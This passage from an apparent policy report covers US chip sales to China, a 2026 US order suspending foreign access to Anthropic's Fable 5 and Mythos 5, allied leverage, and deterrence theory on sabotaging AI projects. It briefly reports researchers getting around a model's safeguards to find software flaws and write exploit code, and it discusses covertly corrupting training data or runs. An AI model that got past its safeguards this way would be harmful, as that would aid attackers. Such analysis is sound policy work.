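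Beijing was responsible for much of the delay. In 2025 it had already discouraged companies from buying the H20, after questioning Nvidia about alleged security flaws, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October. In July 2026, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited quantities of the H200 for training models but should prefer Chinese processors for running them. CNA cites a report that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

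On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200s and related chips to China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that the company did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

### Was this forced transfer?

The strongest evidence that Washington gave way to a threat comes from the measures it dropped in 2025. In a public deal, it suspended the ownership rule in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth controls. Lutnick and Bessent both tied the H20 to the trade talks, and officials had little reason to invent an explanation that made the government look weak. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) also reports current and former Commerce Department officials saying that export controls had taken second place to trade negotiations.

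However, Washington had imposed all of these restrictions only weeks or months before it gave them up. If officials adopted some of them partly to have something to trade, as Bessent's remark implies, then Washington lost little by dropping them. China mostly regained access it had recently lost. The H200 was different because the United States had not allowed China to buy a chip that powerful since the controls began, but the evidence of coercion is much weaker in that case.

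No public record shows that China threatened to cut off minerals unless it received the H200. Trump wrote that he had informed Xi of the decision and that Xi had responded positively, which sounds more like announcing a decision than giving in to a demand. But Republic World, which carries a Reuters report, describes the licensing arrangement as negotiated between Washington and Beijing. In December 2025, two senior Democrats, Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks, asked the Commerce Department for the text of any agreement between the governments. Such a text could settle much of the question, but none is public.

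Beijing's behaviour after the decision is also evidence against coercion. A government that had forced a rival to sell it chips would be unlikely to leave hundreds of thousands of them in warehouses. It might do so if it wanted to be able to buy the chips without depending on them, or if its ministries disagreed. The H200 decision also did not give China the easier access to advanced memory that its negotiators wanted, as the Financial Times reported in August 2025. Chinese companies need this memory to make their own AI chips.

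Company lobbying explains the timing at least as well. Huang campaigned for months against the restrictions, met Trump shortly before the reversal on the H20 and met him again days before the H200 announcement. Nvidia wanted the sales whether or not China made threats. But Huang's earlier lobbying had failed to stop Washington from imposing the H20 restriction, so his influence alone does not explain why the policy changed in July. China's pressure over rare earths may have made Trump more receptive.

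Revenue is a less convincing explanation. In August 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell their weaker chips in return for 15% of the proceeds, and he later raised the government's share to 25% for the H200. If every approved chip had sold for $27,000, a 25% tariff would have raised about $6 billion, roughly a thousandth of what the federal government collects in a year. The revenue made the sales easier to defend, but it is too small to be the main reason for them.

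The administration said that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to it. Kessler said in January 2026 that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. If the administration believed this, it would have wanted to sell even without a threat.

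The H20 reversal was therefore probably forced in part, while the H200 decision was mainly voluntary, though Washington made it during a truce it did not want to break. Congress did not share the administration's preference. Days after the rule appeared, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict such exports, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

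China's leverage proved limited in November 2026, when Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of chips abroad days before a summit with Xi. China's Commerce Ministry said this violated the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures, but it then extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January 2027. Its pause on the wider rare-earth controls runs only to 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, so Beijing can renew the threat within weeks. But the threat did not prevent Washington's rule, which probably affects more compute than the licensed sales had delivered.

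### What the chips add to Chinese compute

The effect on the balance of power depends mainly on how many chips arrive. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. If a tenth of that was in China, as Epoch's later figures suggest, the country had the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, though it has more and faster memory, so the number of H200s sold to China can be roughly compared with that total.

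| Chips counted | H100 equivalents | Increase in China's compute |
|---|---|---|
| All that Washington approved | About 880,000 | About 60% |
| Those reportedly stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | About 40% |
| Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 | Under 90,000 | About 6% |

Introl's *The H200 Paradox*, a vendor's blog post, cites think tanks that expected a much larger increase, 250%, if sales reached the legal cap. That cap allows far more chips than Washington approved, and the think tanks may also have started from a lower estimate of Chinese compute. The same post puts Huawei's planned output for 2026 at 600,000 Ascend 910C chips. If each has about 80% of the computing power of an H100, the approved American chips would have supplied almost twice as much computing power as Huawei's planned output for the year.

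Illegal supply may already matter more than the licensed deliveries. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. This is far more than anyone has documented, and the estimate relies partly on private data and on trade statistics that also cover ordinary servers.

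### Do sales preserve the American lead?

Huang told Congress in December 2026 that a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry, and that American companies should compete there within national security limits. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that the Trump administration also argued that the chips were generations behind the latest ones. If Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei will find it harder to win them over, and Nvidia can spend the revenue on better products.

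Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, rejects this argument. The Korea Times quotes him as writing that China is determined to develop its own chips "one way or another", so American sales only help it during the years this will take. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping chips from its Chinese competitors, as Nvidia does in selling to them. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objects that officials compare exports with the best American chips. He thinks they should use the best chips China can make in volume as the standard, and allow only exports that are slightly better.

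The disagreement depends on what limits China's chipmakers. If they have spare factory capacity and lack customers, American competition takes orders from them and slows their progress. If they already sell everything they can make, American chips add to China's supply without taking much business from Huawei. The evidence for 2026 mostly supports Amodei. Huawei's output is small because it has limited access to chipmaking tools. Chinese demand is so high that, according to CNA, sellers were asking more than $900,000 for a server with eight H200s by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier.

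Beijing's import policy also undermines the dependence argument. Beijing admits a limited number of H200s for training and reserves much of the other work for domestic chips, so it gets what Chinese companies cannot yet make while protecting Huawei's market. Even so, Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion. Huang's case would be stronger if China's factories expanded enough to compete for those orders. But China could then do without the chips, and a threat to withhold them would give Washington little influence.

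## What can allies do when frontier models are withheld from them?

Six months after Trump agreed to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chip, his administration barred all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, from using two American AI models. Dean Ball, who briefly served in that administration, wrote that he had "no words" for a government that would export advanced chips to China and ban Britain from using the best models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

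### The June order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that would use it to defend software against attack. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

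Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the danger. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a White House official told Politico the government had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort.

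Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It later found that several other models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If so, the order did little to stop hostile governments, which could download Kimi. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of revenue at stake, and the government did not publish its own evidence.

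The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department regularly uses such letters to stop sales to particular Chinese customers, but had never issued one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

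Mayer Brown, a law firm, questioned why the letter based a worldwide ban on a rule about particular countries. The firm also objected that the letter treated remote use of a model as an export, although the department's export-control agency had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. Lawyers later raised a similar doubt about the November rule on rented chips. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order.

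Other critics questioned the government's motives. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Nearly 80 cybersecurity experts objected that the order took good tools away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had improved its safeguards and promised the government earlier access to future models, but was still discussing when foreign partners could use Mythos 5. Public accounts describe a settlement between Washington and an American company,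 and don't mention any ally helping to reach it.

### Britain's loss of early access

AISI, the British institute that tests models, had received both models before their release in June. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

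Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. According to Mint, the official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Either the policy had exceptions, or American officials had already tested Astra.

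Washington reversed its decision within weeks. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again test leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan credited a recent meeting King Charles hosted for ministers and technology executives, while The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan did not list the other models, so it is unclear whether AISI received Mythos 5.1. He also conceded that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

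Early testing is worth much less than general use. It helps a government warn banks and power companies about what a new model can do, but they still cannot use the model. AISI tested Fable 5 before its release, but British companies lost access to it in June anyway.

### What allied governments said

The European Commission said in June that it was assessing the effects of the order. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the shutdown another reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026)). Neither threatened retaliation. The American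 order strengthened the case for plans that predated it. The Commission had proposed measures to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology earlier that month, and Canada had published a strategy with similar aims.

British ministers were also cautious. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government emphasised AISI's early access and its own £1.6 billion of spending on British AI. The minister said sovereignty was less about controlling models than about having technologies "that no one else can live without". One member defended Washington, pointing out that American companies had lost access to the models too. Politicians outside government were blunter. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a nation that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

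### Machines, markets and electricity

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. If the Netherlands stopped exporting these machines, the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips could not expand. No public evidence suggests that the Dutch government has threatened to do this to obtain AI models. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) mentions Dutch opposition to a new American measure, but that measure concerns China's access to chips.

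The threat would also work slowly. Factories would keep running the machines they already have, so a ban on new ones might take more than a year to reduce the supply of chips, and by then the withheld model would be obsolete. Refusing to repair existing machines would hurt sooner. But ASML depends on American parts, including light sources made in California, and Washington could block their export. A Dutch government could more easily refuse to tighten its own limits on sales to China, which would earn ASML money instead of costing it. Washington would probably see this as helping its main rival.

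The EU has two laws it could use to put pressure on foreign developers and governments, but it could not easily use either to regain access to a withheld model. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information about general-purpose models, test them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But the Act covers models on the European market, so a developer doesn't break it by withholding a model. Fining Anthropic over its other models would punish it for obeying its own government. A 2023 law against economic coercion allows the EU to restrict trade with a country that tries to force a change in European policy. The June order would not easily qualify as coercion, because it demanded nothing from Europe. The Commission did not publicly threaten to use either law to restore access.

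Allies could also offer land and electricity for data centres. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute told Germany's Science Media Center that Europe could not develop models to compete with Mythos. He suggested contracts that guarantee access in return for data centre investments, backed by trade threats. A contract with Anthropic alone would not have helped on 12 June, because the company had to obey the order wherever its computers were. The American government would also have to guarantee access, and no ally is publicly known to have obtained such a guarantee.

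Some allies have little electricity to offer. Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, pointed out that German power generation had fallen to its 1985 level. Norway has more to bargain with because it has plentiful hydropower. In November it agreed with Britain to explore joint work on compute and military AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The agreement may pool the two countries' strengths, but it contains no demand on the United States. Once a foreign company has built a data centre, the host country gains some power over the company because the building cannot be moved. But using that power would deter the next investor.

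### Testers and spies

Testing expertise is the only one of these levers that an ally has openly used. AISI has roughly 100 employees, some from British intelligence agencies, and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). American developers that work with AISI gain a skilled outside check on their models. Britain has also used AISI to build partnerships. In October it renewed one with Canada, under which the two will share information on AI risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). It has offered AISI's help to other countries as well, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

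It is hard to tell how much this expertise contributed to the reversal in October. AISI was just as skilled in September, when it lost access, and the United States has its own testing centre, so it doesn't depend on Britain's. Narayan and The Telegraph describe lobbying and conversations, but ministers have an interest in making their diplomacy look effective. AISI's skills will become less useful if it repeatedly lacks access to the newest models.

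Britain and Canada exchange large amounts of intelligence with the United States. Neither has publicly threatened to share less if models are withheld, although such a threat would probably be secret. Making one would be dangerous for Britain, which relies heavily on American satellites and interception. Britain could argue more cooperatively that its government networks also hold American secrets. If the White House tests models first so that Americans have time to secure their systems before a model spreads, it has reason to give Britain the same time. There is no public record of whether British officials made this argument.

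### Models of their own

Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin thinks Europe needs to develop and run its own capable models. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen says Europe also needs several suppliers, because companies may stop publishing open weights. In the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, proposed a British model that would cost "millions of pounds, not billions". Such a model might be useful, particularly for British records and public services, but it could not replace Mythos.

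If Britain spent the entire £1.6 billion (a little over $2 billion) on a data centre, it could get about 40,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, assuming each cost $50,000 including its share of the building and network. Running at 40% of their peak performance, those chips would take about a year to train a model as large as Grok 4, which came out in 2025. But only part of the money is for chips. Britain could train a respectable model by cooperating with other countries or using better methods, but it is too far from the frontier to force a deal by threatening to catch up.

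Allies can already fall back on open-weight models, which Washington cannot switch off. Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said these might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Most of the best ones are Chinese, which makes them awkward for defence ministries to use. A six-month lag could also matter greatly when attackers have the newer model.

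### When Britain lost the atomic bomb

Britain had lost access to an American technology before. In 1941, after British scientists had done the most to show that an atomic bomb was feasible, the Americans proposed a joint project, but the British government hesitated. By the time it wanted to combine the two efforts in 1942, the Americans had moved ahead, and they soon began to limit what they told the British.

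Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt restored atomic cooperation by signing the secret Quebec Agreement in August 1943. Each country promised not to use the atomic bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it without the other's consent. British scientists then went to work at Los Alamos.

Congress did not know about the two leaders' agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, or McMahon Act, which prohibited the government from sharing information about nuclear weapons with any other country. The agreement had not bound Congress, and AISI's access in September 2026 was fragile for a similar reason: its voluntary agreements with developers did not bind the White House.

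Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. Its claim to half of the uranium that it and the United States bought from the Belgian Congo gave it leverage comparable to that of the Dutch. In January 1948 it let the United States have all of the Congo's ore for two years and gave up its right to a say in American use of the bomb. In return it received information in nine technical areas, none of them weapons design. It could not easily demand more because it needed American economic aid.

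Talks about closer cooperation collapsed in 1950, when Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs for spying. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952. In 1954 Congress relaxed the law slightly, letting allies learn the size and effects of American weapons but not how to build them. Britain did not regain access until more than five years after its test had proved it could make a bomb.

### Why Washington relented in 1958

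The order of events helps to separate the possible causes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1957 | Britain tests its first hydrogen bomb design, which falls well short of the intended megaton |
| 4 October 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite |
| 25 October 1957 | President Eisenhower promises Prime Minister Macmillan that he will ask Congress to change the law |
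| 8 November 1957 | Britain tests a hydrogen bomb of 1.8 megatons |
| 2 July 1958 | Eisenhower signs the amended law |
| 3 July 1958 | The two governments sign the Mutual Defence Agreement |

Eisenhower made his promise three weeks after Sputnik and two weeks before Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test. The test therefore cannot explain the promise, though American officials already knew that Britain was close, and it may have helped persuade Congress. The amended law allowed the president to share weapons designs only with allies that had made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons, and only Britain qualified. This is the best evidence that Britain regained access because it had shown it could develop nuclear weapons without American help. But Congress may have chosen the condition partly to help Britain without having to help the rest of NATO.

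Sputnik suggested that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, which gave the United States a reason to combine its scientific work with Britain's. Eisenhower also wanted to repair relations after the Suez crisis of 1956, when he had forced Britain to abandon its invasion of Egypt. Britain was about to accept 60 American missiles on its territory, from which they could reach the Soviet Union. The United States was also considering a halt to nuclear tests, which Britain was reluctant to join unless it received American data. Britain had this last source of leverage only because it could build and test weapons of its own.

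France's case shows that building an independent bomb was not enough to get American nuclear secrets. France tested an atomic bomb in 1960 and a hydrogen bomb in 1968, but the United States did not offer it an agreement like Britain's. Washington trusted Britain more and expected it to follow American policy more closely. Britain's weapons probably made sharing legal and also less risky, since the Americans had fewer secrets left to lose. Sputnik best explains the timing of the agreement with Britain.

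An ally that copied Britain's nuclear path with AI would have much less time. Twelve years passed between the McMahon Act and the 1958 agreement, whereas a frontier model loses its lead within months. Britain regained early testing in October 2026 after only six weeks, without having a frontier model of its own. But it received much less than in 1958, when it obtained designs for weapons it could build itself. If it asked for the weights of a model like Mythos, the United States might again want proof that Britain could nearly make one.

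The 1958 agreement has also lasted, backed by a law Congress passed for the purpose. AISI's restored access has no such public guarantee, and Washington could end it with another request to the companies.

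## Could the threat of war or sabotage force a leading state to share?

A rival such as China might threaten to bomb a data centre to gain access to American models, whereas Britain, which lobbied Washington for access, would never have done so. No government is publicly known to have threatened to attack another country's AI industry unless that country shared its technology, so the evidence has to come from bargaining theory, the judgments of strategists and past attacks on nuclear programmes.

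A leading state would give in to a threat only if it thought the rival might carry it out. The rival has the most reason to attack if it expects to be at the leader's mercy within a few years but still has some chance of preventing this.

### Why a coming shift in power can ruin a deal

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that agree on how a war would end should both prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why they sometimes fail to settle. First, states keep their true strength and determination secret and have an incentive to exaggerate both. Second, a deal can fail because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

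Robert Powell developed the second reason in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). If power is about to shift quickly, the rising state can promise to be generous later, but nothing will make it keep the promise. Its rival may then prefer a preventive war, begun now to stop the rising state from becoming stronger.

Suppose a leader in AI and its rival dispute a prize worth 100, such as control of a region. War would cost each state 10, and the winner would keep the whole prize for good. The rival would currently win with probability 0.5, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to it. Both states know these numbers and care only about average gains. If they don't fight now, they divide the prize after the leader finishes a powerful new AI system. Either state can reopen an earlier agreement at that point, and what they receive before then is too small to matter.

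If the new system cuts the rival's chance of winning to 0.1, the leader would expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a later war, so it would concede at most 20 to avoid that war. The rival does better by fighting now, even though both would prefer a peaceful division based on today's odds.

Now suppose that the leader shares enough technology to keep the rival's chance of winning a later war at *p*. The leader could then expect 100(1 − *p*) − 10 from that war, so it would concede up to 100*p* + 10. That reaches 40 only if *p* is at least 0.3. But if the leader has all the bargaining power, it will offer only what the rival could gain by fighting later, 100*p* − 10.

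| Rival's later chance of winning | Most the leader would concede | If they split the savings from peace equally | If the leader has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The rival stays at peace only if it expects at least 40. With an equal split, this means the rival's chance must not fall below 0.4, and if the leader has all the bargaining power, it must not fall at all.

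In this example, a threat of war could force the leader to share. War today is worth 40 to the leader, while sharing enough to keep *p* at 0.3 and then conceding 40 leaves it with 60. But the leader could also avoid war by cancelling the system, which would keep the odds at 0.5 without giving the rival anything.

### What the leader would have to hand over

The commitment problem becomes less severe if the leader can give something now that it cannot take back. In the example, an irreversible gift worth 20, plus the 20 the leader would still concede later, would match what the rival expects from war. The leader cannot take back a copy of a model's weights, but it can cut off network access. A rival that fears the leader's future power should therefore demand weights, chips or training in the methods.

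Even receiving the weights would reassure the rival only briefly. In the earlier example, a leader with ten times the rival's chips could train a much larger successor years before the rival could. The rival's chance of winning might stay above 0.3 for a few months after the transfer, then fall as the leader developed better models. To prevent this, the leader would have to keep sharing new models or help the rival obtain far more compute. Here too, the leader could break a promise to share the next model.

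### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known application of this reasoning to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It is about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If only one state had superintelligence, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states and keep that position.

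Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect other powers to sabotage any project that seems likely to produce such a lead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. The United States could threaten a Chinese project, and China or Russia could threaten an American one. They think the threat already exists because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

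The rival would begin with espionage, to learn what the project was doing and where it was vulnerable. It would then turn to covert sabotage, in which hackers or bribed employees might corrupt the training data or spoil a training run so that the model performed poorly. If this failed, the rival could openly attack the computers that control a data centre's cooling or power supply. It could then fire missiles at the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The paper suggests that governments explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that an attack on a computer does not grow into a general war.

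Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mainly present the threat of sabotage as a way to stop a bid for dominance, but a rival could also use it to demand access. Beijing might tell Washington that it will disrupt the next large American training run unless it receives a copy of the finished model. Washington would have to believe both that China will attack if refused and that it won't attack once it has the model. The second may be harder to establish. Karl Mueller of RAND warns, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that sharing technology may make rivals less suspicious but also tends to make them better able to attack. Chinese engineers who came to install an American model, for example, would learn much about how to sabotage the next one.

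### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want their government to race for superintelligence with a programme like the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing is self-defeating. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and would have good reason to attack it before it was finished.

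Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. The rival might not grasp what superintelligence could do, the leader might keep the project secret, or the rival might think it could still win the race. They consider secrecy unlikely because the project would be so large. The third exception fits present conditions best, since Chinese models trail American ones by months and their developers can reasonably hope to catch up. The first may also apply, because Xi Jinping's praise for open models in his speeches about AI does not show that he expects an American model to neutralise China's nuclear weapons.

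They assume that superintelligence would bring such an advantage in order to show where the assumption leads, without claiming that it is true. If AI strengthens armies only gradually, the case for racing and the motive for attack are both weaker. They propose a verified agreement that nobody will build superintelligence, rather than a transfer of technology. They argue that each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to do so. A race would also increase the danger of losing control of the AI and of concentrating power at home, so an agreement to stop would address risks that sharing would leave in place.

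### How likely is a preventive attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, examines three ways in which such pressures could lead to war. It considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and they keep this judgment in the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

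Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*. One is the expected shift in power, including how fast it will come and how long it will last. The others are how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether the attacker thinks a later conflict is inevitable. The last includes the fear that a stronger rival will make intolerable demands without fighting.

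An attack becomes attractive only when a government expects a large and lasting loss of power, thinks force can prevent that loss, and believes it can avoid a ruinous war. If armies and companies adopt AI slowly, as Jeffrey Ding's account of earlier technologies suggests, a trailing state has time to catch up and little reason to risk an attack. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks much depends on whether national leaders believe in the technology's extreme potential. The claims that companies like his use to attract investors could also frighten a foreign government.

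Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A trailing state must act on a forecast, while a state that already has AGI knows that it works and may have better weapons because of it. The leader would then be more likely to attack than the trailing state, which would be in a poor position to demand a share.

At least one American strategist has discussed such an attack. According to press accounts, Jacob Stokes wrote in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, that the US government should in some circumstances consider striking Chinese data centres, even before China develops AGI. He added that officials would have to weigh the risk of a general war. Chinese officials can read the report, although it is not government policy.

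China may also have better options than attacking. Mueller suggests that it could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and then put them to better use. Sabotage would delay the research China hoped to copy. Chinese developers have so far stayed close enough behind American ones that a threat of war looks unnecessary.

### Could a rival see the shift coming?

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that large, rapid shifts in power usually come from a state's decision to build weapons, whereas Fearon and Powell mostly treated such shifts as events outside states' control. If a rival can see that decision, it can threaten war, which deters the state from starting to build. War becomes likely when the rival cannot see the decision, because it may attack on weak evidence for fear of discovering the weapon too late. Sometimes it attacks a state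 that is building nothing. Debs and Monteiro's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which found no active nuclear weapons programme.

Their argument supports MAIM if AI projects are visible and counts against it if they are not. Satellite photographs can show a data centre and its power lines, but not which model is being trained there or how good it is. Two other contributors to the Kreps collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, expect breakthroughs to remain fairly public because companies want customers. They may be too optimistic, since leading American developers already withhold some of their best models for a time.

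The rival must also decide what would justify an attack. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everybody recognises a nuclear attack, but AI development has no comparable event. A model may slowly take over more of its developer's research, and American and Chinese officials could honestly disagree about when this became intolerable. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, lists the usual conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat to respond, and concludes that MAIM as proposed does not meet them.

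Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. In their view, governments will feel the impulse to sabotage whether or not anyone approves of it, so it is sensible to add measures that stabilize the situation. The measures in the original paper partly answer the objections. Inspections would make projects more visible, and a declared sequence of responses would make the red line clearer. But rivals would have to agree to inspections that expose valuable secrets, and by the time they did, they might be close to an agreement that made the threats less important.

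The reply also gives a better reason to expect sabotage than to expect the threat of sabotage to work. A government may be willing to act but do so too late, or against the wrong project. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that uncertainty about AGI could increase the pressure for preventive action but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over an unclear danger. Uncertainty is mostly a disadvantage for a rival that wants to force a transfer, because it would struggle to name the model it wanted or to check that the leader had not handed over an inferior one.

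### Would sabotage work?

Missiles can disable data centres. During its conflict with the United States, Iran damaged Amazon's data centres in the UAE in March 2026 and also hit one of the company's sites in Bahrain. But these attacks don't show that a rival would dare to fire at data centres in Virginia or Texas, because Iran was not trying to stop a training run and neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons.

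An attack would also have to hit many targets. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so reducing it to China's level would require destroying around 86% of American compute without losing any Chinese compute to retaliation.

A smaller attack could still stop one project, especially if the developer trains its best model at a single site. Suppose the developer divides the work evenly among ten sites and keeps saved copies of the model. If an attacker destroys three sites at the start, a 100-day run takes about 143 days. That 43-day delay would not make up for a six-month lag. According to Clark, the RAND researchers recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres for this reason. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) base a whole strategy on such resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their strategy does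 not depend on winning the race or slowing it down.

Covert sabotage might achieve more with fewer resources. Someone who subtly corrupts a training run could waste months of work before the developer notices. The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel, which destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran soon replaced them. An AI developer could similarly restart from an earlier copy of its model, though checking that the copy was uncorrupted might take a long time.

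An attacker could also strike the things that all the data centres depend on. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes strikes on the energy supply among the attacks that the theory predicts, and Mueller adds strikes on chip factories. Losing TSMC's factories in Taiwan would badly slow the growth of American compute. But the United States would keep the chips it already had, and those may be enough to finish the model that alarmed the attacker.

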